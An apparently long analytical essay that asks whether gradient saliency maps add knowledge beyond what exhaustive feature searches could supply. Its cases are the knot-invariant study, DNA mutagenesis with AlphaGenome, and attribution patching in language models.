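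*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) appears to disagree, stating that results can differ between networks with different weights even if their predictions are identical for every input. This is correct if "predictions" means the chosen categories, since two networks can choose the same category with different probabilities. But if their outputs are identical for every input, their gradients must be too.

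However, two networks could agree on every knot in a census and still have different gradients, because the gradient depends on their outputs at the points in between. Their gradients can also differ when their outputs are close everywhere. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10.

This counts against describing saliency as a view inside the network, as *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* does when it defines saliency as any effort to extract information about a model's "inner workings". In Creel's terms, the input gradient reveals neither the algorithm nor its implementation, because different algorithms for the same function have the same gradient. This partly supports Duede, who denies that the saliency step removed the opacity that philosophers worry about, though his own reason was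 that the inputs were transparent. But the gradient does supply information about the learned function, which the mathematicians could not have written down from the weights.

### Three common variants

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value: *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a straight-line estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. For the invented knot, the products are 2, 1.2 and −3.2. Setting λ to zero lowers the slope by 2, as estimated, but setting *a* to zero also lowers it by 2, not 1.2, and setting *b* to zero raises it by 8, not 3.2. Multiplying cancels the units, so kilometres and metres give the same score, but the score depends on which value is recorded as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compared two networks that computed the same outputs for handwritten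 digits, one with brightness recorded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input gave different results. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, so if black is 0, the method cannot highlight a black ball on a white background.

**SmoothGrad** addresses noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved from one photograph to another that looked identical to a person and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. They therefore add random noise to the input *n* times and average the gradients:

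(1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + ε), with each ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

They recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The maps looked cleaner, though they judged this by eye because they had no correct map for comparison. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed averaging the gradients around a point to reduce the effect of outliers. Unlike the knot study's average, SmoothGrad stays close to one input and can keep the gradients' signs, so it doesn't fix the problem of a zero gradient at a peak. For example, at *a* = 1.9 and *a* = 2.1, with λ = 10 and *b* = 2, the derivatives with respect to *a* are about 0.07 and −0.06, which nearly cancel.

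**Integrated gradients** deals with peaks and flat stretches. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*.

In practice, integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The scores for all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For the function that goes flat at 1, the derivative along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so *x* gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. The method also corrects the score of *a* for the knot with λ = 10 and *a* = *b* = 2. Starting from a rectangle with the same λ and *b* but *a* = 0, it gives *a* the entire slope of 2.5.

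The scores depend a good deal on the baseline, though. If λ also starts from 0, they become about 1.73 for λ and 0.77 for *a*, with the function and the knot unchanged. The scores also depend on the path. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the first number, while an older method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the features can change, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these methods "somewhat subjective". They argued that theirs was the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike, but later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restores uniqueness by adding requirements.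 Under one of these, affine scale invariance, the scores must stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes and the baseline is converted to match.

### From sensitivity analysis to current use

Davies and colleagues compare their method to sensitivity analysis in classical statistics, and Baehrens and colleagues trace theirs to the same source. Statisticians had long asked how much an estimate changes when they remove one data point. Baehrens and colleagues asked instead how a prediction changes when one moves a data point, and defined the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the predicted probability. To make this work for any classifier, including those that return only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's labels and differentiated that.

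Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks for images in 2013. They computed the derivatives for all the pixels in a single backward pass, and for colour images they kept the largest of each pixel's three values. They also used the maps to locate objects in an international competition, starting from the most salient pixels and drawing boxes around the objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%. But their network had been trained only on the names of the objects, never on their positions, so the maps contained information about location.

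The variants followed in 2016 and 2017, mostly for images, text and DNA. The 2021 study went back to the plain gradient, using it for the knot scores and for a second problem. For the second, the team trained a network on graphs built from pairs of permutations and kept the vertices where the absolute derivative of the loss was in the top 1%. Certain kinds of edge appeared among these vertices more often than expected, which led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graphs in two, and then to another theorem.

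Plain gradients remained in use in 2025. In *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants*, Lindsay and Ruehle trained separate networks to predict 18 knot invariants and used saliency to compare them. They treated each network's saliency scores as a vector and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Networks for invariants that mathematicians know to be related tended to group together. Input gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so a high cosine shows that two networks respond to the same features in similar proportions. The networks may still compute their answers in quite different ways, although a summary of the study presents the grouping as evidence of similar internal representations.

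## Could a search over the inputs replace the gradient?

Duede's case against saliency depends largely on his claim that a "simple combinatorial approach" could have found the same three knot measurements. He doesn't specify the approach, and at least three procedures would fit. A researcher could make small changes to each input feature of the trained network, make larger changes to each one, or train new networks on subsets of the features. These procedures require different amounts of computation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

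### Nudging each feature

The closest substitute for the gradient is to estimate each derivative by slightly changing one feature at a time and recording the change in the loss. With *n* features this takes *n* + 1 evaluations, including one for the unchanged knot.

The estimates are accurate if the nudge is small. For the invented knot with λ = 10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the derivative of the natural slope with respect to *a* is 1.2. Nudging *a* by 0.1 gives an estimate of about 1.11, and nudging it by 0.01 gives about 1.19. Moving *a* by 0.1 in both directions and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 1.201, but this takes one more evaluation.

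Backpropagation finds the derivatives for all the features at once. In an ordinary layered network, the forward pass multiplies each weight once by the value of a unit. The backward pass multiplies each weight once by a derivative from the layer above, so it takes roughly as much computation. The gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the network, while nudging 12 features one at a time takes 13 evaluations.

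This saving hardly matters for the knots. There are about 2.7 million knots and the network has nearly 200,000 weights, so nudging every feature of every knot takes about 7 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish in minutes at most. The saving is much larger for the knot team's second problem, where some of the graphs have 362,880 vertices. Nudging one number per vertex would take 362,881 evaluations for a single graph. If each evaluation took a tenth of a second, the nudging would take about ten hours, compared with a fraction of a second for the gradient.

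Duede is right about this substitute, since the gradient is only faster and slightly more precise. But the values from nudging the inputs are also saliency scores, because they measure the same trained network's sensitivity to its inputs. The knot team could have done without backpropagation, but they may still have needed to find out what their network responds to. Duede also writes of searching for the "most predictive" properties, which suggests a different kind of search.

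### Shuffling or removing a feature

A larger change can reveal effects that a nudge misses, such as that of *a* on a knot where the slope is at its peak. One common method shuffles a single column of the dataset, such as λ, so that each knot receives another knot's value. If the trained network's accuracy drops sharply, the network was relying on λ. Another method, occlusion, replaces the feature with a fixed value, such as its average. Each method needs about one pass through the data per feature, so it takes about as much computation as nudging.

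Shuffling also has a weakness, because it produces combinations of values that no real knot has. *KAN* exploits this by training a network to distinguish the data for real knots from data with shuffled features, then using the trained network to look for relations among the invariants. One relation it recovered is that the volume of the cusp, which is fixed by the length and height of the parallelogram, equals half of λ*b*. (*KAN* gives the real part of μ in place of the height, probably a slip, since the real part can be negative and a volume can't.) Shuffling λ without changing the cusp volume therefore produces mostly rows that describe an impossible cusp. The original network never trained on such rows, so a drop in its accuracy may partly reflect how badly it handles unfamiliar input.

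### Training new networks on subsets

The third procedure trains a new network on a chosen subset of the features instead of examining the original network, then compares the two networks' accuracy. This retraining test measures predictive sufficiency, which seems closest to what Duede had in mind.

The number of networks to train depends on how many subsets of the features one tries. An exhaustive search tries them all. Forward selection trains fewer networks. It trains one on each single feature and keeps the best feature, then trains one on each pair that includes that feature, and so on. Reaching three features out of 12 takes 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 networks. The table gives the number of networks for the 12 features that Davis counted, the 17 that *KAN* used, and the vertices of the largest graphs.

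| Search | 12 features | 17 features | 362,880 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset | 4,095 | 131,071 | A number with over 109,000 digits |
| Every set of three | 220 | 680 | About 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Forward selection to three | 33 | 48 | 1,088,637 |

The team reported that each network took several hours at most to train. At three hours each, training 33 networks one after another would take about four days, 220 about four weeks, and 4,095 about 17 months. Using several machines or smaller networks would shorten these times. The team could therefore easily have searched the knot features.

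Trying subsets of vertices is impossible for the graphs, both because it would take too much computation and because the vertices of one graph don't correspond to those of another. The volume of one knot does correspond to the volume of another, so one can leave volume out of the whole dataset, but there is no general way to leave "the same" vertex out of every graph.

Forward selection saves computation by skipping most subsets, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the target is the product *x*₁*x*₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither feature alone predicts the product better than chance, so in the first round they look no better than ten irrelevant features. A network trained on all 12 can learn the product, and its gradient then identifies both. Starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time also handles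 this case, but going from 12 features to three requires training another 72 networks.

Davies and colleagues list stepwise forward selection and occlusion among the available techniques, and say they find gradients particularly useful because they are conceptually simple, flexible and easy to calculate with standard software. They don't say that the alternatives would have failed, which fits Duede's view that they chose gradients for convenience.

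They also didn't rely on the gradient alone. It saved them from testing many subsets, but retraining on the three chosen features showed that those were enough. The saving in training time was modest, since they also trained the full network ten times for their error bars, though a search with similar error bars would have needed repeated runs too.

### Two identical features

The gradient and the retraining test can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose two features are equal in every example, and the target is *y* = *x*₁. Each function in the table fits the data perfectly.

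| Learned function | Derivative for *x*₁ | Derivative for *x*₂ | Output at *x*₁ = 3, *x*₂ = 3 | Output at *x*₁ = 3.1, *x*₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂ | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 |

The two features are always equal, so no test on more data of the same kind could tell these functions apart. Saliency still picks out *x*₁ for the first function, *x*₂ for the second, and both for the third, with much larger scores. These scores are derivatives of the output. The gradient of a squared-error loss would be zero throughout, since none of the functions makes an error. Shuffling *x*₁ also distinguishes the functions. It ruins the predictions of the first, has no effect on the second, and causes errors ten times as large in the third as in the first.

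Whichever function the original network learned, a new model trained on *x*₁ alone or *x*₂ alone can predict the target perfectly. Retraining therefore shows what information the features carry about the target, but not which feature the original network used. Finding out how that network would behave if a faulty instrument changed *x*₁ but not *x*₂ would require the gradient or some other test of the network itself.

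The function a network learns can depend on where its training started. For a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ whose two features are always equal, the loss has the same derivative with respect to both weights, so training changes both by the same amount and preserves their difference. If both weights start at zero, they both end at ½. If they start at 9.5 and −9.5, they end at 10 and −9. The saliency scores therefore partly reflect the starting weights, which is a good reason to repeat the training from different random starts, as the knot team did.

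The knot data contain some redundancy of this kind. Because the cusp volume is half of λ*b*, anyone who knows λ and the cusp volume can work out *b*, and anyone who knows *b* and the cusp volume can work out λ. Three different sets therefore carry the same information:

- λ, *a* and *b*
- λ, *a* and the cusp volume
- *a*, *b* and the cusp volume.

In a search that included the cusp volume, all three sets of inputs should be about equally accurate with enough training. The search would therefore give no reason to prefer the first set, which contains the sides of the parallelogram and leads most directly to the natural slope. Saliency would not reliably identify that set either, since a network could use any of the three.

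### What later work on the knots found

*KAN* reports some of the comparisons that a search would make. A network given only the real part of μ reached 65.0% accuracy, while one given only the imaginary part reached 43.8%. A network given both parts and λ reached 78.2%. The paper presents the first two figures as evidence that the real part matters more, contrary to its reading of the original saliency scores.

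These accuracies can't settle that disagreement, because they measure how well a model can predict the signature from only some of the inputs, while the original scores measured how much the trained model's output changes when an input changes. Reflecting a knot reverses the sign of both *a* and the signature, and leaves *b* unchanged. If a dataset contains knots and their mirror images equally often, a model given only *b* can't predict the signature's sign. If the model also has *a* and λ, its output may still depend strongly on *b*, since the formula for the slope divides by *a*² + *b*². The imaginary part can therefore have a high saliency score even if it is nearly useless alone.

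*KAN* also ranked the features without a separate attribution step. It drew each connection in the network more or less faintly according to its strength, so that the important features were visible in the diagram. It also turned a trained network into a formula. A search for a ratio of two polynomials produced a formula close to the natural slope. However, another attempt produced a formula that ignored *b* and still reached 77.8%. Someone who compared this with the 78.2% for all three features might have stopped at two and left out *b*, which is needed to calculate the slope.

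*KAN* presents its 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters (adjustable numbers) as a large improvement on the original network's 78% with about 300,000. SHI-Labs' *CompactNet* (2024), a later code repository from a university group, suggests that the original network was larger than it needed to be. It reruns the knot team's notebook with smaller ordinary networks, one of which reached 81.60% with 122 parameters after longer training from a chosen random seed. The table gives some results with the original seed and training limit, for networks trained on all the features and then on only the salient ones.

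| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | All features | Salient features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 190,214 | 81.38% | 80.14% |
| 50, 50, 50 | 6,714 | 85.13% | 81.65% |
| 50, 50 | 4,164 | 87.15% | 82.65% |
| 5, 5 | 204 | 82.19% | 81.33% |
| 3, 3 | 122 | 77.72% | 76.24% |

In 11 of the 12 network sizes that SHI-Labs tried this way, accuracy was higher with all the features, by as much as 4.5 points in the best-performing network. These are mostly single runs from a repository that hasn't been peer-reviewed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But they suggest that the remaining features carry some information about the signature that the original network failed to extract. Whether three features are enough depends partly on how well the networks being compared are trained.

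The success of such small networks also supports Davis, who argues that the knot problem never needed deep learning. He says deep networks do best when there are many low-level features, no small subset of them determines the answer, and the relation is immensely complex. The knot problem had about 12 features, of which three mattered, as well as millions of examples and a fairly simple formula. He thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) would have been more suitable. He didn't run such an analysis, and a purely linear method would have had trouble with a formula that divides by *a*² + *b*². Still, a network with six hidden units is much closer to conventional statistics than one with 900.

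Duede thinks that the team could have done without saliency, and Davis goes further, thinking that they could have done without the deep network as well. Oxford Mathematics disagrees, pointing to the huge number of knot invariants. But the mathematicians had already narrowed these down before training the network, so the total number is weak evidence of how hard it was to choose among the ones they used.

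Davis says his objection "does not at all apply" to the permutation graphs, known as Bruhat intervals, where the number of features was enormous and their relation to the answer was complex. He accepts that analysing the network showed the mathematicians, unexpectedly, that certain kinds of edge mattered.

Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022) have since run a much larger search of knot invariants, described in *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*. They tried to predict each of 53 invariants from up to three others, which gave over 700,000 possible experiments. They skipped any combination for which they had data on 1,000 knots or fewer, and report results from about 199,330 experiments. They also filtered out relations they had already found with fewer inputs, so that the larger experiments would pick up only joint effects. Most of their interesting results were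 relations between single invariants.

So a search through sets of up to three invariants is practical, at least with fairly small datasets and networks. In the same paper, a search also found a better input than any that had been ranked. The researchers wanted to predict an invariant called ε from the Jones polynomial, which can be computed for any knot. They evaluated the polynomial at five random complex numbers and chose the best of the five using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. A network trained on that value alone reached 82.01%. They then scanned a whole region of complex numbers and found one that gave 96.11%. This doesn't necessarily mean the ranking was wrong, since the better number was not among the original five.

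In another case, a ranking and a scan agreed. Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *(K)not machine learning*, describe using relevance propagation to find a value of the Jones polynomial that predicts a knot's hyperbolic volume. When they fitted a simple formula at many points on the unit circle, the error was smallest near the point they had found from the ranking. Neither case tests gradient saliency itself, but both show that the result depends heavily on which candidates people supply.

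### The injectivity radius as a counterexample

A search that rewards accuracy might have led to the natural slope but not to the theorem. In the original study, the slope alone matched the accuracy of all the features together, so the search would have stopped at the three measurements that define the slope. It would have left out the volume and the injectivity radius, which also appear in the theorem.

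The injectivity radius matters mainly for heavily twisted knots, which random sampling rarely produces. A feature like this can be essential to a statement that holds for every knot yet barely affect average accuracy. Every feature had a saliency score, and the injectivity radius had one of the highest after the top three.

This is a problem for Duede if he means a retraining search that stops when accuracy stops improving. Nudging avoids the problem because it would reproduce the whole saliency ranking, including the injectivity radius. A retraining search could continue past the third feature, and a fourth round would require training only nine more networks. But if the differences in accuracy were tiny, the choice of a fourth feature would be mostly noise.

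A better response would be to change what the search tries to predict. Once the mathematicians had found counterexamples to their first conjecture, they could have searched for features that predict the gap between the slope and twice the signature. The injectivity radius would probably have stood out as a predictor among heavily twisted knots. Nobody reports having tried this, but it is an ordinary use of feature search and needs no gradients.

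It is also unclear how much saliency contributed here. Craven and colleagues write that a saliency map determined all four invariants in the theorem, which can't be quite right, because the signature was the target of the prediction and the mathematicians invented the slope after seeing the scores. They may or may not have tried the injectivity radius because of its score. If the other features do improve accuracy, as the SHI-Labs results suggest, a search with better-trained networks might not have stopped at three features.

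The counterexample therefore works against one version of Duede's claim. The features that predict best on average may not include every feature a theorem requires, so we can't assume that a search for the best predictors could replace every use of a saliency ranking.

### Does "possible without it" mean "nothing added"?

Suppose a search would have found everything the mathematicians needed. Whether saliency then added nothing epistemically relevant depends on how much weight to give to what people could have done in principle.

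Humphreys argues that philosophers of computational science should consider what is possible in practice. He was replying to philosophers who doubted that computer simulation raises new philosophical issues. One of them had written that people could, in principle, work out everything in a simulation without computers, and Humphreys calls this kind of claim a "philosophical fantasy". His example is a weather simulation that finishes long after the weather has happened, which is useless as a prediction even if every step is correct.

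Humphreys wrote this before the knot study and didn't discuss saliency. He accepts arguments about what is possible in principle for some purposes, such as showing that some kinds of knowledge are out of reach for anyone. In his view, all such arguments idealise the people doing the inquiry, and should be judged by whether the idealisation suits the purpose.

For the knots, Duede's argument needs very little idealisation, because four days of training is a realistic alternative. Humphreys's objection therefore has little force there. For the graphs, training a network for every set of three vertices, at three hours each, would take about 2.7 trillion years, which is a fantasy in Humphreys's sense. But nudging the vertices of one graph would take only hours, on the assumption above. So an argument from what was possible without backpropagation can succeed even where retraining is unrealistic.

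Duede could also point out that a large input doesn't always require a large search. Each edge in these graphs corresponds to swapping two items in a permutation, and nine items allow only 36 swaps. Someone could train 36 networks, leaving out the edges for a different swap each time. But this works only if they already know a useful way to group the edges and guess that it is the one to try.

His best reply to Humphreys is about what "epistemic" means. Duede defines opacity in terms of the factors that bear on whether scientists may make a claim, and how long a calculation took is not normally one of them. If a fast method and a slow one produce the same list of features, the list is equally good evidence either way. On this view, Humphreys is right that speed changes what scientists can achieve, but that doesn't mean it changes how well their evidence supports a claim.

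This reply works better for justification than for discovery, and Duede places the network in the context of discovery. There, scientists are deciding what to investigate with limited time, so a hint is more useful when it takes less work to get. A team that has to train hundreds of networks to follow up each idea will follow up fewer ideas, and may never find some of the connections it would otherwise have found quickly.

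Duede himself relies on practical limits when he defends neural networks. He writes that scientists' breakthroughs with deep learning "far exceed what they would have been able to do without such systems". But in principle, mathematicians could eventually have found λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²) without a network, by comparing every short formula in the known invariants with the signature. If the possibility of a slower route shows that saliency added no knowledge, it also shows that the network added none.

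Duede could accept this and say that the network and the saliency scores are both practical aids that the proof doesn't need. That would leave his main thesis about justification intact, but it would remove the contrast he draws between a network that gives scientists reasons to pursue a hypothesis and a saliency method that merely saves computation. The saliency scores also gave the mathematicians a reason to pursue a formula in λ and μ rather than in the other invariants. That reason would have been just as good if another method could have supplied the scores.

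## Gradients compared with exhaustive testing in DNA and language models

The knot team didn't run a search alongside their saliency scores, so nobody knows exactly how well the two would have agreed. Researchers working on DNA and on language models have compared exhaustive tests with their gradient shortcuts on the same trained networks. Like nudging, these exhaustive tests change one thing at a time in a fixed network, but the changes are much larger.

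### Changing every letter of a DNA sequence

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Most human DNA doesn't code for proteins, but some of it controls how active genes are. It does this partly through motifs, which are short patterns of letters where certain proteins bind. Biologists train networks to predict laboratory measurements from the sequence, such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to these proteins. They then want to know which letters a prediction depends on.

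*Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) describes the most common method, in silico mutagenesis (done on a computer rather than in a cell). It replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with each of the three others in turn, runs the network on every altered sequence, and records how much the prediction changes. A sequence of *L* letters takes 3*L* evaluations plus one for the original, so 251 letters take 754.

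One gradient can estimate all of these changes. The network receives each letter as four numbers, one for each possible letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). Replacing A with C lowers the first number from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 1. The straight-line approximation therefore adds the derivative for C and subtracts the derivative for A:

change in *f* when A becomes C ≈ ∂*f*/∂*x*_C − ∂*f*/∂*x*_A.

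The same subtraction works for any letter at any position. A single gradient contains all 4*L* derivatives, enough to estimate all 3*L* changes.

This is called a first-order Taylor expansion. For a knot, one could make the step smaller until the approximation was good. But DNA has nothing between A and C, so even the smallest change is large for the network. Only a comparison with exhaustive testing can show whether the estimates are accurate.

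### How closely the estimates agree

Sasse and colleagues made this comparison with a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 81 cell types. They trained it on about 286,000 regions of 251 letters, then ran both methods on 9,158 regions from a chromosome they left out of training. For each region and cell type, they calculated the correlation between the exact changes and the estimates. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

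They also trained the network from four different random starts, to see how much the exhaustive results themselves vary.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive test and gradient estimate, same network | 0.70 |
| Exhaustive tests of two networks from different starts | 0.58 |
| Gradient estimates from two networks from different starts | 0.52 |

Sasse and colleagues conclude that the approximation's error is within the uncertainty of the networks, and that the estimates are good enough for finding the motifs a network has learned. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn about DNA, since a motif that disappears when the network is retrained is weak evidence about biology, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to learn what one particular network does. The exhaustive test gives exact values for that network, and with a correlation of 0.7, a straight line fitted to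 the estimates accounts for only about half of the variation in those values.

For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters, the exhaustive test took about 40 minutes and the gradient estimates took 11 seconds. The speed-up grew with the length of the sequence, from 25 times at 251 letters to 8,000 times at 20,000. Yuzu, a faster exact method, reuses parts of the calculation. In tests, it was five to ten times faster than ordinary mutagenesis but couldn't run on sequences longer than 2,000 letters. It also doesn't work with every kind of network.

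The average correlation between the gradient's estimates and exhaustive testing was 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, but had fallen to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted new regions most accurately. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple additive effects, which a straight line captures well, and only later learns how letters depend on one another. A change to the training procedure raised the correlation to 0.82 but made the predictions worse. Close agreement between the two methods therefore isn't a sign of a good network, and the gradient may become less reliable as a network learns such dependencies.

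Some motifs also appeared only in the gradient estimates. A biologist with only the estimates could not tell these motifs from the others, but could test any motif exactly with a few dozen evaluations.

### Directions that no DNA sequence can take

One simpler reason a plain gradient disagrees with the exhaustive test is that it also measures what happens when all four numbers at a position rise together. In a real sequence those numbers always add up to 1, so no change of letter can raise them all. The network never saw inputs with a different sum in training, so its behaviour on them is arbitrary.

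Suppose the original letter is A, and the derivatives at that position are 5.2 for A, 5.0 for C, 4.9 for G and 4.9 for T. A plain gradient, or gradient times input, gives this position a high score of 5.2. But the estimated effect of changing A to C is 5.0 − 5.2 = −0.2, and for G and T it is −0.3. The choice of letter hardly matters, and nearly all of the score comes from the effect of increasing all four letters' input values at once, which no change to a DNA sequence can do.

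*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this part by subtracting the average of the four derivatives from each, which takes one line of code. In the example, the average is 5.0, which leaves 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The paper reports that at 10–20% of positions in a typical map, the gradient was more than 45° away from the directions that DNA can take, so the correction removes more of the gradient than it keeps. At 5–15% of positions, the angle was over 60°.

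Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences, each 200 letters long, into which they had inserted known motifs. They trained every network design 50 times from different starting points. The corrected maps matched the inserted motifs more closely for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They warn that the correction removes only this one source of noise.

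In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction, because it runs the network only on possible sequences. The Taylor estimate doesn't need it either, because adding the same number to all four derivatives leaves the differences between them unchanged. Sasse and colleagues show that averaging the Taylor estimates at each position produces the correction. They also found that these estimates agreed better with the exhaustive test than the raw gradient did. The exhaustive test was therefore useful both for checking the gradient and for deriving the right formula, since it defined exactly what the gradient was meant to estimate.

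### What AlphaGenome uses

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes about a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along them. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) mostly interpret its predictions by using in silico mutagenesis on short stretches of DNA. In one case they used a 20-letter window around a mutation, which requires 60 altered sequences. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, which applies AlphaGenome to mutations linked to severe disease, uses a 170-letter window, which requires 510.

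At these lengths the gradient saves little time. AlphaGenome scores one mutation in less than a second on a modern graphics processor, so testing every mutation in a window of 170 letters takes under nine minutes. Testing every letter of a full input would take about 3.1 million evaluations, or up to 36 days on one processor. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* describes the free online service as probably unsuitable for more than a million predictions.

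An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from many thousands of letters away, and biologists want to know which enhancers act on which genes. Avsec and colleagues added a score calculated from AlphaGenome's input gradients to an existing model that predicts these pairs. The combined model matched the results of laboratory experiments better than any earlier model at every distance they tested.

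The paper's main text doesn't explain this division of labour, but the two tasks suggest a reason. A geneticist with a patient's mutation wants to know the effect of changing that letter, which mutagenesis calculates directly. A gradient estimate would save only a second of computing time and would introduce error. Someone looking for enhancers has hundreds of thousands of letters to consider and needs only a rough idea of which stretches matter. The current version of the software, AlphaGenome 2, supports both uses, since it can also return input gradients for inputs of about 131,000 or a million letters, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*.

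Google DeepMind has since run the exhaustive test on the whole human genome. Its *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes. At one second per prediction, this would take one processor about 285 years, or a thousand processors three and a half months. A few years ago, an argument from what a search of the genome could find "in principle" would have sounded fanciful. The results take up a petabyte, and geneticists can look up a mutation without running the model. In one unsolved case of rare disease, researchers used a score from the Atlas to pick out a mutation in a gene linked to severe epilepsy, and laboratory experiments supported the predicted effect.

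Even this search tests only one change at a time. Testing every pair of changes in a sequence of 251 letters would take over 280,000 evaluations, and the effect of one change can depend on another. Avsec and colleagues studied an insertion near a gene called *TAL1* that contributes to a form of leukaemia. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on the gene. With the insertion present, the inserted motif raised the predicted activity of *TAL1*, and a nearby motif already present in the normal sequence began to affect the prediction too. Testing every single-letter change in the normal sequence would have given that second motif a score of zero.

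Testing a network exhaustively is also different from testing DNA exhaustively. Laboratories have measured the effects of changing the letters in some short regulatory sequences, and AlphaGenome's predictions had an average correlation of 0.57 with those measurements. Fitting a further model to combine several kinds of prediction raised this to 0.65. The network's exact results are therefore about as far from the laboratory measurements as the gradient estimates in Sasse and colleagues' study were from the exact results for their network. Replacing a gradient with an exhaustive search of the network removes the error in the gradient estimate, but the network's predictions still differ from the measurements.

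### Replacing activations inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its components include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons. On a given text, each component computes one or more numbers, called its activation. Researchers want to know which components are responsible for a particular prediction.

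Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use two short texts as an example. One names Barcelona as a city and leaves the model to supply the country, and the other does the same for Beijing. Activation patching runs the model on the Barcelona text, but replaces the activation of one component with the value it had on the Beijing text. The rest of the calculation then continues from there. If the loss for "Spain" rises sharply, that component matters for the prediction:

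effect of component *n* = *L*(Barcelona run with *n* set to its Beijing value) − *L*(Barcelona run).

Exhaustive testing takes a separate run of the model for each component at each token position. For a text of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion weights has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect of *n* = (*n*_Beijing − *n*_Barcelona) · ∂*L*/∂*n*.

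It takes one run on each text and one backward pass. Like the formula for DNA, its formula multiplies a derivative by the size of an actual change.

Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations inside the network, while the saliency scores for the knots are gradients with respect to the inputs. Networks with identical input gradients can still have different internal ones, so attribution patching can provide information about how a network computes its output that input gradients can't. It is therefore more direct evidence for the value of gradients as estimates than for the value of input saliency.

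### Where the estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They compared it with the exact effects and with several faster versions of the exhaustive test, such as patching components in groups. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the other methods. But it sometimes gave a very low score to a component with a large effect, and they traced these misses to two causes.

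One is a flat region, like those that cause trouble for input gradients. An attention head applies softmax to a set of scores to give each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first depends on the difference between their scores. If the difference is 8, the weight is 0.9997, and small changes to the scores barely affect it. If patching changes the difference to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, but the gradient at the starting point hardly reflects this.

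| Method | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −0.880 |
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.003 |
| Average of gradients at five evenly spaced points along the way | −0.892 |

Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the attention heads together takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

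The last row of the table uses the idea behind integrated gradients. It averages five gradients taken along a path, which reduces the error in this invented case to about 1%. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* adapts this idea to RNA sequences, as a better substitute for exhaustive mutagenesis than the plain Taylor estimate. With enough points, the average gives the exact effect of patching a component, provided that only this component moves along the path. But every component needs its own path, which takes more computation than patching it. To keep the saving in computation, one has to move all the components together from the Barcelona values to the Beijing values and compute all the gradients at each point. This moves out of the flat region, but each estimate also depends on how the other components have changed.

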